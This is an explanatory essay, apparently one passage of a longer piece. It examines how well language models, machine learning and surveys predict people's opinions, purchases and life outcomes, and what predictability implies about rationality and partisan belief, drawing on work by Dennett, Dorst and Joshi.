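Post-training is a likely cause of hyper-rationality, since developers reward chatbots for correct answers. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, which found that post-training made models less like people across model families and sizes. Fine-tuning on people's real choices can bring some human limitations back. In one experiment, participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial player in economic games, and they did better with people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned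 this way, also did better with people, correctly predicting 64% of their moves and 35% of the artificial player's.

If a county tests a new fare system on digital twins of its passengers, the result could depend on which model it uses. Twins that are more rational than the real passengers would probably all work out whether a monthly pass is cheaper than single tickets, so the county would underestimate how many people will pay too much.

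## How predictable are people's actions and lives, by any method?

Most of the predictions so far were about what people say or how they choose in an experiment. A county planning a bus line also needs to know what people will do. Maria might say in a survey that she would buy a monthly pass, but keep driving because her shift ends after the last bus. Her answer, and a model's correct prediction of it, would then both mislead the county about whether she would ride the bus.

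### Ratings of products nobody could buy

Before developing a product, companies often ask people how likely they would be to buy it. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict the results of 57 such surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 participants. Two of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the others for the consultancy PyMC Labs.

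When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, GPT-4o usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers then had it write a short reply in words, and measured how close the reply was in meaning to five reference statements, one for each rating. This method gave a much more realistic spread of ratings and ranked the products better, reaching "90% of human test–retest reliability".

Nobody took these surveys twice, however. The researchers simulated a retest by repeatedly splitting each survey's participants into two random halves. If $R_{\text{halves}}$ is the correlation between the two halves' average ratings across the 57 products, and $R_{\text{model}}$ the correlation between the model's averages and those of one half, the score is

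$$\frac{R_{\text{model}}}{R_{\text{halves}}}$$

A score of 0.9 means that the model's ranking of the products agreed with one group of people's ranking nearly as well as another group's did. It doesn't measure how well the model predicts which person likes which product. The score can also exceed 1, for the same reason that a model can outperform an individual's retest. If the two groups' averages correlate at 0.64, a model that predicted the true averages exactly would correlate at 0.80 with either group and score 1.25.

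Maier and colleagues also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. When they left the demographic facts out of the prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the overall spread of ratings even better, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%.

The products were only proposals, so there were no purchases to compare with the ratings. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, but that doesn't show how many people would buy a new toothpaste shelved next to their usual one. Maier and colleagues note that simulated consumers can't fully capture influences such as tight budgets and exposure to marketing. The method could help a company decide which ideas to test further. Whether it predicts sales depends on how well people's stated intentions predict them, which the study didn't measure.

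### Shopping sessions and characters in books

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on records of 230,965 actions by 3,526 Amazon customers in 31,865 shopping sessions. At each step, a model received the text of the current web page and everything the customer had done so far in the session. It had to predict the next action exactly, including the words of a search or the product clicked.

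The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.9% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model fine-tuned on other sessions, was right 17.3% of the time. In a second dataset, with 51 shoppers, GPT-4.1 was right 21% of the time and the fine-tuned model 35%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Some of the failures would be hard to avoid. One customer searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, and might not make that typo again. The models also weren't given the product photos. In the main dataset they had no information about the customers from before the session, so the test measures how well a model can continue a shopping trip, which is a different task from predicting a person using detailed information about them.

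Predicting whether a session would end in a purchase should be easier. Lu and colleagues scored these predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted purchases that happened) and recall (the share of actual purchases that the model predicted).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

DeepSeek-R1, the best prompted model, scored 0.20, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.34. Of all sessions, 14% ended in a purchase. If the share was the same in the test sessions, a rule that ignores the customer and always predicts a purchase would have a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.24. DeepSeek-R1 would then have done worse than this rule, and the fine-tuned model somewhat better.

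Real customers often look around and leave, but the prompted models made too many purchases. The models also tended to stick with their first search, whereas customers searched almost three times per session on average. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because developers test shopping agents on whether they complete a purchase.

*How Far are LLMs from Being Our Digital Twins?* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) also tests predictions of behavior, but with weaker data. Its benchmark, BehaviorChain, contains 15,846 actions by 1,001 characters in novels and biographies, and a language model extracted the actions from the books. Given a character's profile, history and earlier actions, a model has to pick the next action from four options. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

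An author chooses which actions to describe and usually makes them fit the character and the plot, whereas nobody arranges a real person's day this way. Some of the books may also have been in the models' training data, and a language model wrote the three wrong options, with instructions to make each reflect a different personality. The benchmark therefore measures how well models follow a story, and its 57% can't be compared with the 12% from real shoppers.

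### The Fragile Families Challenge

Language models may be the wrong tool for predicting what happens to people. The best-known test of other methods is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study that had followed thousands of American children born around 2000 and interviewed their parents, caregivers and teachers. The organizers gave 160 teams the data from birth to age 9 and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the family had experienced material hardship, an eviction, a layoff or job training.

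The teams had nearly 13,000 variables per family, and they knew the outcomes for 2,121 families. The organizers then scored the predictions on other families with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is what happened, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average outcome in the training data. Predicting that average for everybody scores 0, and worse predictions score below 0. The best model for grades scored 0.19, so its typical error was only about 10% smaller than if it had predicted the average grade for every child ($\sqrt{0.81} = 0.9$). The teams didn't predict the other five outcomes accurately either.

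The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model that used four variables chosen by an expert. The errors also depended much more on the family than on the method, so if one team badly misjudged a child, the others usually did too.

Scoring the predictions by the percentage that were correct could have made the results look excellent. *The InterModel Vigorish* points out that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Predicting "no eviction" for everyone would therefore be right about 94% of the time.

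Six outcomes is a small sample, and others might have been easier to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) therefore used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

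They also compared each winner with a model that used just one automatically chosen variable. The median gain was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median $R^2$ was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

The most predictable outcomes were mostly things that change slowly or follow a regular course, such as height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other. For height, the full procedure scored 0.62, while a model using only the child's sex scored 0.33. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the simpler model, it also scored 0.62. A large lead over a very simple benchmark can therefore disappear when one obvious variable is added to the benchmark.

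Cantrell and colleagues have so far used half of their sample and plan to check the results on the other half. They used standard machine learning and leave open whether newer methods would do better. Still, their results make it unlikely that the Challenge happened to pick six outcomes that are unusually hard to predict.

### More people or more facts

More data could mean records of more people or more facts about each person, and these remove different errors. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate the two with a standard formula. If $X$ stands for the facts a model has about someone, $Y$ for the outcome and $\hat{f}(X)$ for the prediction, then

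$$\underbrace{E\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big]}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}} + \underbrace{E\big[(\hat{f}(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big]}_{\text{learning error}}$$

Suppose a model has only one fact about a group of people, which is that they live near a bus stop. Half of them take the bus twice a week and half take it six times, so the average is 4. The model was trained on too few people and predicts 5 for everyone. Its squared error is 9 for the first half and 1 for the second, an average of 5. Learning error accounts for 1 of this, because the model has the wrong average, and irreducible error accounts for the other 4, because people with the same record behave differently. Data on more people would correct the prediction from 5 to 4. The model could distinguish the people who ride twice from those who ride six times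 only if it had another fact about them, such as whether they own a car.

"Irreducible" thus means irreducible with these facts. But as researchers collect more facts, the number of possible combinations grows so fast that few people share any one combination, which makes the averages harder to learn. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that adding facts without enough people can make predictions worse.

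To find out what the models had missed, the researchers interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose child had done much better or worse than the Challenge's best grade model had predicted. The children's names are pseudonyms. Bella had a stable early childhood, but then her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades fell. Charles normally did well at his online school, but in the one term that counted for the study, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His average that term was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. No survey at age 9 could have recorded either event.

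The survey missed other facts that already existed by age 9. Lola's mother was involved in dangerous illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got Lola ready for school and her grandparents gave her an address in a better school district. Lola's average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey had chosen "not very close", the lowest option, to describe her relationship with her mother. The interviews revealed physical fights and times when her mother threw her out of the house, but the model's data didn't distinguish her from a child who was a little distant from a parent.

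These explanations are plausible, but the researchers found them after the fact. Many children with helpful grandparents get poor grades, and someone who talks to a family for long enough can find a reason for almost any outcome. The lead interviewers didn't know the children's actual or predicted grades, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. What mattered in one family was also mostly irrelevant in others, so the interviews didn't produce a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

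### Why other figures look so much better

In 2010, the physicist Chaoming Song and colleagues estimated from the phone records of 50,000 people that an ideal method could predict a typical person's location with at most 93% accuracy. They measured the entropy of each person's hourly locations and converted it into a maximum accuracy with Fano's inequality, as Bagrow and colleagues later did for tweets. The result seems to contradict the findings above, but no method in the study reached that maximum.

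It is high largely because people stay in one place for hours. Suppose Maria is at home until 7 a.m., at the hospital until 4 p.m., at a shop until 5 p.m. and then at home again. If we ignore her travel time, the rule "she is where she was last time" gives these results.

| What the rule predicts | Predictions per day | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Where she will be in ten minutes | 144 | 98% |
| Where she will be in an hour | 24 | 88% |
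| Which place she will go to next | 3 | 0% |

Maria's day is the same in every row, and only the time step and the target differ. A fair baseline would also use her routine. Song and colleagues found that people were at their usual place for that hour about 70% of the time, so guessing the usual place achieves much of the 93%. Such predictions can help a phone company estimate how busy its towers will be, but they are less useful for predicting whether Maria will take a new job across town.

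The Danish model life2vec attracted similar attention. Its developers trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on government records of six million people (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026, *LifeSentence*). They treated each life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. News reports said life2vec could predict with 78% accuracy who would die within four years.

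But that figure comes from a test group in which half the people had died. Among 10,000 ordinary middle-aged people, perhaps 200 would die in that time. If the model were right about 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive, it would correctly predict 156 deaths and wrongly predict that 2,156 survivors would die. A prediction of death for any one person would usually be wrong, because only 7% of the people predicted to die would do so. Predicting survival for everyone would be right 98% of the time. The model might still be useful to an insurer, since the people it predicted would die would be more than three times as likely to die as the average person.

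### Lives written out as text

Researchers have since begun to use language models for such predictions. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes how to turn a person's records into a text that a language model can read. One advantage is that the model has already learned, for example, that an apprenticeship usually leads to a vocational certificate, so it doesn't have to learn this from the records.

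Liu and colleagues used this advantage in LifeSentence, a model with 24 billion weights that they fine-tuned on the lives of about 65,000 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel. Given someone's life up to a random point, it predicted the type of the next recorded event correctly in 61.6% of cases. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, was correct in 58.2%. LifeSentence's lead was much larger when the models also had to predict the person's age at the event, with 35.3% correct against 15.0%.

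These figures are far better than the Challenge's, but the target is easier to predict. There are only 20 types of event, and some follow others almost automatically, such as the end of military service after its start. The next event may also be soon. When the researchers instead gave LifeSentence a future event and had it predict when that event would happen, it was off by 4.2 years on average.

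Another group of researchers used language models to predict the education of Britons born in 1958 from their essays. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that the predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. The researchers caution that the results may not apply to today's pupils.

In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) compared old and new methods through a contest. Using data up to 2020, 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in 2021–2023. Some teams used government registers with the family, job, income and housing histories of about 4 million people. Others used detailed surveys, with known outcomes for 987 people. The table shows F1 scores. The first row gives the score for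 predicting that everyone would have a child, when 15% of the people in the registers and 22% in the survey did.

| Method | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a child for everyone | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Simple model with basic demographic facts | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Stated intention to have a child | not recorded | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.57 | not entered |
| Fine-tuned life2vec | 0.57 | not entered |
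| Best model, using decision trees | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The best models' F1 scores were three times as high as the demographic model's. This overstates their advantage, because the demographic model predicted that someone would have a child only when the probability was above one half, while several teams had tuned this threshold to raise their F1. Predicting that everyone would have a child also scores higher than the demographic model.

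The best register model identified 64% of the people who had a child, but 45% of those it predicted would have a child did not. Its overall accuracy works out at about 87%, compared with 85% for predicting that nobody would have a child. As with eviction, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model identifies a less common outcome.

The language model and life2vec did slightly worse than decision trees, although both were designed to use the order of events in a life. Data on more people wouldn't have helped much either, since the best register model improved little after the first 100,000. Knowing people's intentions helped more. A model using only stated intentions scored 0.64, and two of the survey models scored substantially lower without them. F1 scores depend on how common the outcome is, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but the best survey model also had smaller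 errors when the researchers tested both kinds of model on the same people.

People's stated plans are therefore an imperfect guide to what they do, but here they were the most useful single piece of information. Having a child is an important decision that many people have thought about. Maria may have thought about her answer on the bus pass for only a few seconds, so it could be a much weaker guide to what she will buy.

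### Where the unpredictability comes from

Some of the error arises because the same person may answer, click or perform differently from one day to the next, as the retests of survey answers showed. Averaging several measurements removes part of this noise. In the study by Cantrell and colleagues, the median $R^2$ was 0.06 for scales that combine several measurements and 0.02 for other outcomes. Similarly, it should be easier to predict how often Maria takes the bus in a year than whether she takes it next Tuesday.

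Unmeasured circumstances also limit prediction. In the births contest, adding the register model's predictions to the best survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people with both kinds of data, so each dataset contained information the other lacked. Genetic data and health records might add more. But some facts are too private or too expensive to collect, and many, like Lola's neighbor, matter only to a few people.

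Chance would limit prediction even with a perfect record of the past. Sivak and colleagues estimated the effect of one kind of chance by simulating a population in which everybody's plans are known and never change. Couples who want a child start trying at once, but whether they conceive in a given month and whether the pregnancy succeeds are both random. To have a child within three years, a couple has to conceive within about 27 months. A quarter of couples with a 5% chance each month would fail to do so ($0.95^{27} = 0.25$), and no questionnaire could identify which ones. Some couples who don't want a child have one anyway because contraception fails.

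The best possible F1 in this simulation was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76, so this kind of chance explains only part of its errors. The simulated ceiling is more likely too high than too low, because the simulation leaves out people separating, losing their jobs or changing their minds. It could still be too low, because fertility differs between couples for reasons that medical data might partly reveal.

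The time between the record and the outcome matters for the same reason. Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions over a day to be much easier than predictions over six years, because less can happen in between. Anyone using a model in practice also has to apply it to a later period than the one it was trained on. Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same years, so even their low scores may be somewhat higher than a model would get in practice.

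Finally, a prediction about someone can change what happens if that person or anyone else acts on it. The births contest took place in 2024, after the births it asked about, so no prediction could affect them. But if a school learns that a child like Bella will probably struggle and gives her a tutor, the prediction may turn out wrong because the tutor helped her.

A forecaster can sometimes allow for such reactions. Suppose a county publishes a turnout forecast of $q$ percent before the vote on the bus tax, and high forecasts make people feel their own vote isn't needed, so actual turnout is $80 - q/2$ percent. A forecast of 60% would lead to a turnout of 50%, but a forecast of 53.3% would come true, because it solves $q = 80 - q/2$. With one person and a yes-or-no action, there may be no such solution. If Maria is determined to do the opposite of whatever the county predicts, any prediction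 she hears will be wrong. The county could still predict her action correctly if it didn't tell her the prediction.

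## Does being predictable mean that a person does not respond to reasons?

Suppose a model is given only Maria's party, age and town, and predicts that she will vote against the bus tax. She does, and explains that the new buses would run empty. Her reason may still have made a difference, even though the model predicted her vote without it.

Joshi, in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*, describes the traditional ideal of a thinker who follows the evidence wherever it points and doesn't believe things because they are comfortable or popular. People can fall well short of this ideal and still respond to reasons, in the sense that better evidence for a view makes them more likely to hold it. The argument that predictable people don't do even that has three premises:

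1. A few facts about a person, such as party, age and town, are enough to predict their view on a new question.
2. Those facts have nothing to do with the merits of the question.
3. If such facts are enough to predict the view, then they produce it, and the merits don't.

The evidence that a few facts are enough to predict what a person will say or do is weak. In the study by Park and colleagues, a model given only demographic facts did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. Political identity is more informative about issues that divide the parties, but even there it leaves much unexplained. Joshi's *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?* cites a survey of 406 Americans on nine such issues, including abortion, guns and the minimum wage. Ignoring the sign, the correlations between how liberal or conservative people called themselves and their answers were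 between 0.48 and 0.58. Squared, these figures mean that political identity accounts for 23% to 33% of the variance in answers. A few facts come closest to being enough when people choose between candidates, because most people vote for their own party.

Longer records allow better predictions, but this doesn't show that people fail to respond to reasons, because the records often contain their reasons. A twin that uses Maria's remark about the empty bus is predicting her view from her reason for holding it.

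Facts about a person can also be relevant to the merits of a policy. Maria's shift ends after the last bus, so she would gain less from the tax than someone who works in the daytime. Other facts predict a view because they help people judge what is true. If researchers asked accountants and poets whether the total on a tax return was correct, occupation would predict the answers quite well. The accountants would mostly be right because they had checked the sum, so their answers would depend on the sum as well as on their occupation.

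Party is harder to defend in this way, since Maria's party doesn't affect how many people would ride the bus.

### Predicting people by assuming that they are rational

People can also be predictable because they respond to reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and developed it in *True Believers* (1981), which describes a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance. The predictor treats someone as a rational agent and works out what that person ought to believe, given what they have had a chance to learn, and what they ought to want. The predictor then expects the person to do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

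In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs. Gardner's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. A listener can predict that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and the wine. Someone who knew only physics would have to calculate the car's path and every near-collision on the way. The listener's prediction is much easier, and it works because the husband will probably do what he has reason to do.

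Chess shows how responding to reasons can make a person easier to predict. A player's move is easiest to predict when only one move makes sense. In most other positions, perhaps half a dozen moves are reasonable, and the prediction is less certain. A player who ignored the merits of the moves would be harder to predict when only one made sense. Similarly, one doesn't need to know people's age or political party to predict that nearly all of them will leave a burning building.

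Dennett says this method can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, though it may predict which side the politician will take. The predictor also has to start by assuming that people are perfectly rational and then adjust, because nobody is. The hyper-rational twins are an example of a model not adjusting enough.

A correct prediction also doesn't prove that someone is rational. Dennett points out that one could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the center of the world and wants to remain there. The prediction comes true, but the story about beliefs adds nothing, because we already knew that lecterns don't move. Similarly, a correct prediction of Maria's vote doesn't show whether the model worked out what she would conclude from the empty bus or looked up how her party votes.

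### When a belief moves in a foreseeable direction

There is one kind of predictability that does seem to count against a person's rationality. Suppose Maria is 50% confident that a new bus line would reduce traffic, and the county is about to publish the results of a trial. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the results will raise her confidence to 0.7 and a 40% chance that they will lower it to 0.2. Her expected future confidence is

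$$0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.5$$

Her confidence will probably rise, but a fall, though less likely, would be larger, so on average she expects no change. If bad results would lower her confidence only to 0.4, the average would be 0.58. She would then expect to be more confident, on average, once she was better informed, which seems to be a good reason to be more confident already.

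The general rule is that a rational person's current confidence in a claim $q$ equals their expected future confidence in it. Philosophers call this reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. It follows from the standard, or Bayesian, account of learning, on which someone who learns $E$ adopts the confidence they previously had in $q$ on the assumption that $E$ is true. If $E_1, E_2, \ldots$ are all the things the person might learn, then

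$$\sum_i P(E_i)\,P(q \mid E_i) = \sum_i P(q \text{ and } E_i) = P(q)$$

The rule limits only how Maria can expect her own confidence to change. A county official who has already seen the results may know which way her confidence will move, even if she is perfectly rational. Dorst (2023) points out in *Rational Polarization* that someone who knows more than two rational people can predict how they will come to disagree. So if a model correctly predicts how Maria will react to an argument she hasn't heard yet, that is no evidence that she has broken the rule, unless she could have foreseen the shift from what she already knew.

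### Dorst's defense of predictable shifts

Dorst thinks people can often foresee such shifts. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether philosophers can properly separate statements that are true by definition from those that depend on facts about the world. Most Oxford students thought this was possible, and most Harvard students didn't, so Cohen could predict what he would come to believe at either place, even though choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about the question.

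On the standard account, such a shift must be irrational. Dorst argues that the shift can be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is rational to be unsure how to respond to that evidence. In his main example, a player called Haley has seven seconds to decide whether letters can fill the gaps in a string such as P_A_ET (they can, with "planet"). A fair coin toss determines whether her string has a solution (heads) or not (tails). Haley knows this, so she should start out 50% confident that there is a word.

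In Dorst's model, Haley finds half of the words that exist. If she finds one, she is certain that there is a word. If she doesn't, she should lower her confidence to 1/3 under the standard account. Dorst adds that solvable strings contain subtle hints, such as looking like a word. When she has missed a word, these hints make it rational for her to be 2/3 confident that there is one, although she can't be sure that she has picked up on them.

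| What happens | Chance | Confidence on the standard account | Confidence on Dorst's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| There is a word, but Haley misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Haley finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Dorst's version is never less accurate than the standard one and is more accurate when Haley misses a word. But she can expect her confidence to rise from 0.50 to 0.58 on average, which breaks the rule.

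Dorst also tried this with real people. Half of them got solvable puzzles when the coin landed heads, and the other half when it landed tails. Afterwards, the first group averaged 57.7% confidence in heads and the second 36.3%. The groups moved apart less in a version with marbles drawn from urns, where the evidence was sometimes weak but people could work out what it meant. The experiment supports Dorst's account of how opinions shift, but it can't show that the shifts were rational.

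He thinks political opinions diverge in a similar way. Suppose Maria reads one study that favors the bus line and one that doesn't. She has spent more time answering arguments for the bus line, so she is better at finding flaws in them and examines the favorable study more closely. If she finds a flaw, she has clear evidence against the study, but if she finds none, she can't tell whether the study is sound or she has missed something. Each search can be expected to make her more accurate, yet a long series of them will predictably turn her further against the bus line.

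### Objections to Dorst

The LessWrong article *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* argues that if Haley notices that a string looks like a word, this is part of her evidence, and she can decide in advance how much weight to give it. Her evidence is then no longer ambiguous, and the rule holds again. The article accepts that real people's beliefs drift in predictable ways, because nobody can keep track of so many probabilities, but it regards the drift as a sign of faulty reasoning. Dorst answers that people can be sensitive to something without being certain that they have noticed it.

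In *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow also defends the standard view. He argues that someone who wants to believe they are popular can't investigate the question in a way they expect to produce mostly favorable evidence. He thinks this supports the principle that people can always tell what their evidence is, a principle Dorst has to reject.

A reader of the LessWrong article suggested a betting argument. With the figures in the table, a trader could buy a ticket from Haley for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. After the puzzle, the trader buys a second ticket from her that pays a dollar if it landed tails, at whatever price she then considers fair. Together the tickets always pay a dollar, but on average they cost only 92 cents. Haley doesn't lose every time, because when there is no word the second ticket costs 67 cents and the trader loses 17.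 So Dorst's proof that such shifts can't expose her to a guaranteed loss still holds, although it covers only bets with terms fixed in advance. But she could foresee losing about 8 cents a round on average, which is an uncomfortable result for a supposedly rational person.

Dorst concedes that large shifts in belief that a person can confidently predict count as rational only by a weaker standard than small average shifts do. If Haley plays many rounds, she can predict that she will become very confident that most of the coins landed heads, although she now thinks this is no more likely than not. To count this as rational, Dorst requires each step to improve her expected accuracy only on the questions she cares about, and he lets her forget the earlier strings. He also accepts that someone choosing a policy for life would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally.

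The critics probably have the better case about an ideal reasoner, while Dorst probably has the better case about what we can reasonably ask of people with limited time and memory. On either view, Haley responds to reasons, because her confidence depends on whether she finds a word. So a predictable drift in someone's opinions doesn't show that evidence has no effect on them.

### Opinions that come in bundles

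Joshi starts from a different pattern, which is that Americans' views on issues such as abortion, the minimum wage and carbon taxes are correlated, even though a view on abortion doesn't logically commit a person to any view on the other two. In the survey of nine issues, a single left–right scale accounted for 44% of the variation in answers.

Joshi argues that this should worry anyone who agrees with one party about everything. If that party is right on all the disputed questions, the other must be wrong on all of them. Ignorance wouldn't explain that, because people who guess on yes-or-no questions get about half of them right. Similarly, when the public takes a hard physics test, the physicists' answers cluster around the truth, while everyone else's are scattered. A second large group that gets everything wrong would need a special explanation. Joshi finds it more plausible that neither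 party is right about everything, so he thinks committed partisans should be less confident.

Bundles can also break the rule about expected beliefs, as Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. He imagines Nathan, who is 50% confident that abortion is wrong, 50% confident that guns increase safety, and sees no connection between the two claims. Nathan is therefore 50% confident that the claims are either both true or both false. But he knows that he will probably join one of the parties. Suppose there is a 40% chance that he becomes at least 70% confident that both claims are true, and a 40% chance that he becomes at least 70% confident that both are false. His expected future confidence that they are either both true or both false is then at least $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$. So he can expect this confidence to rise without knowing which party he will join.

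Nathan could avoid this by assuming from the start that one party is probably right about both questions. Dorst replies that Nathan would still break the rule unless he expected the connection between the claims to weaken later. But Nathan may well have reason to expect that, because Dorst measures the connection by covariance, which shrinks toward zero as someone becomes certain of both claims.

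One reply to Joshi is that shared values connect these seemingly unrelated questions. Someone who cares most about helping the poor might favor both a higher minimum wage and more immigration. Joshi answers that the facts matter too. If a higher minimum wage puts poor people out of work, someone with the same value has a reason to oppose it. He accepts that religion may connect views on abortion and same-sex marriage, but not views on the other issues.

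Joshi thinks the most promising explanation comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who found that liberals judge moral questions mainly by care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. One side could then be wrong about many issues for a single reason, either because those three values mislead conservatives or because liberals give too little weight to values that are a good guide. But Joshi doubts the measurements, because one question used to detect a sense of sanctity is about chastity, which conservatives are more likely to value anyway. Liberals might show a sense of sanctity about the environment instead.

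People may also adopt a bundle because they trust the same sources on every issue. Nobody can study nine policies in depth. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may trust their own party's supporters because they infer that those supporters are more likely to be right. Maria could reasonably oppose the bus tax because people whose judgment she trusts oppose it. Joshi grants that this would be acceptable if Maria had good grounds to think her party reliable, but Maria would still have to explain why the other party is so often wrong.

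Hedden offers such an explanation in *The Rational Partisan*. In his model, some people think independently and have a better than even chance of being right on each question, while others copy all the answers of a randomly chosen opinion leader. If the chance is 60% and there are ten questions, about 6 in 1,000 independent thinkers get everything right. Any particular set of answers with one mistake is rarer, at about 4 in 1,000. The independent thinkers therefore form a cluster around the truth. A second cluster forms around a leader who happened to make some mistakes, although the followers are no less reliable on average than anyone else. Being in a cluster then makes someone more likely to be right about everything.

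Hedden's model shows that bundles don't have to be a sign of irrationality, but it does little to defend partisans. A group of 6 in 1,000 is far smaller than a major party, and Hedden accepts that the cluster around the truth may be small and obscure. He also accepts that if two clusters disagree on a question and there is no other reason to favor either, a member of one should be only about 50% confident of their answer, which is close to what Joshi recommends for disputed questions.

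Joshi allows that both sides may be responding rationally to different evidence. If Maria's news sources report only on empty buses and her cousin's only on full ones, each may draw a sensible conclusion. We could then predict their opinions from what they read, and the fault would lie in how they got their evidence.

### Changing the evidence

To find out whether someone responds to reasons, researchers have to give the same person different evidence and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a county will publish a report on bus use before a vote on a tax. One voter will decide based on the report, while another will follow a party that opposes the tax.

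| | Report finds full buses | Report finds empty buses |
|---|---|---|
| Voter who goes by the report | Votes for the tax | Votes against |
| Voter who follows the party | Votes against | Votes against |

Someone who knew both voters well could predict all four votes, so the two are equally predictable. But if the report finds empty buses, both vote against the tax, and nobody can tell from their votes which of them responded to the report. A held-out survey question has the same limitation, because it records only the answers people give on the evidence they happen to have. In Dennett's related account of what it takes to have beliefs, a complex believer's internal state adjusts to fit changes in its surroundings, whereas a lectern stays put whatever happens.

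As with the letter about the buses, researchers have to compare randomly chosen groups, because reading one report could affect how Maria responds to the other. They could test a twin on each report separately, but they could learn about Maria from its answers only if they had already checked such predictions against real experiments.

Voters who don't change their minds may still have reasons, such as distrusting the county or already knowing how full the buses are, and those who do may be reacting to the report's tone rather than its evidence. A better test would vary the strength of the evidence while keeping the tone, length and source the same. Researchers can also keep the evidence fixed and vary which party supports the tax, as experiments on party cues do, though a voter may reasonably treat a trusted party's support as evidence.

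Someone could respond sensibly to every report in such a test and still hold one-sided opinions, because in ordinary life they read only reports that favor one side. Joshi therefore advises partisans to look for the best evidence and arguments on the other side.

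## What do the results show about the rationality of public debate?

If knowing a person's party were enough to predict their views on buses, guns and abortion, people in a public debate on a bus tax would mostly be repeating views that could have been predicted beforehand. Whether debates are like that depends on how closely people's opinions follow from one another, and on whether people change them when they hear a new argument.

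### How well one opinion predicts another

In *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, Converse (1964) used the word "constraint" for how well some of a person's opinions predict the others, and political scientists have studied it since. For example, someone who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative who also opposes steeply progressive income taxes. Converse argued that such predictions work well for politicians and activists but poorly for most voters. Legislators who insist on tax cuts usually oppose more welfare spending, but ordinary Americans who wanted more welfare services were also keener on cutting taxes.

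Converse thought opinions go together mainly for social reasons. A few people work out which positions belong together, and others receive them as "packages", often without learning why the parts are connected. The packages can also change. By the 1960s, the American temperance movement seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, but about eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

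Converse also found that people's answers to the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960 were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many of them were doing little more than guessing. If so, those people had no real opinions on these questions for a debate to change.

Christopher Achen (1975) and Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues (2008) replied that part of this instability comes from imprecise survey questions. This imprecision also makes opinions look less connected than they are. If the true correlation between two opinions is 0.6, and answers to each question correlate at 0.5 when people are asked again, Spearman's formula for the effect of measurement error gives an observed correlation of 0.30. Averaging four equally good questions on each topic would raise it to 0.48 without any change in people's opinions.

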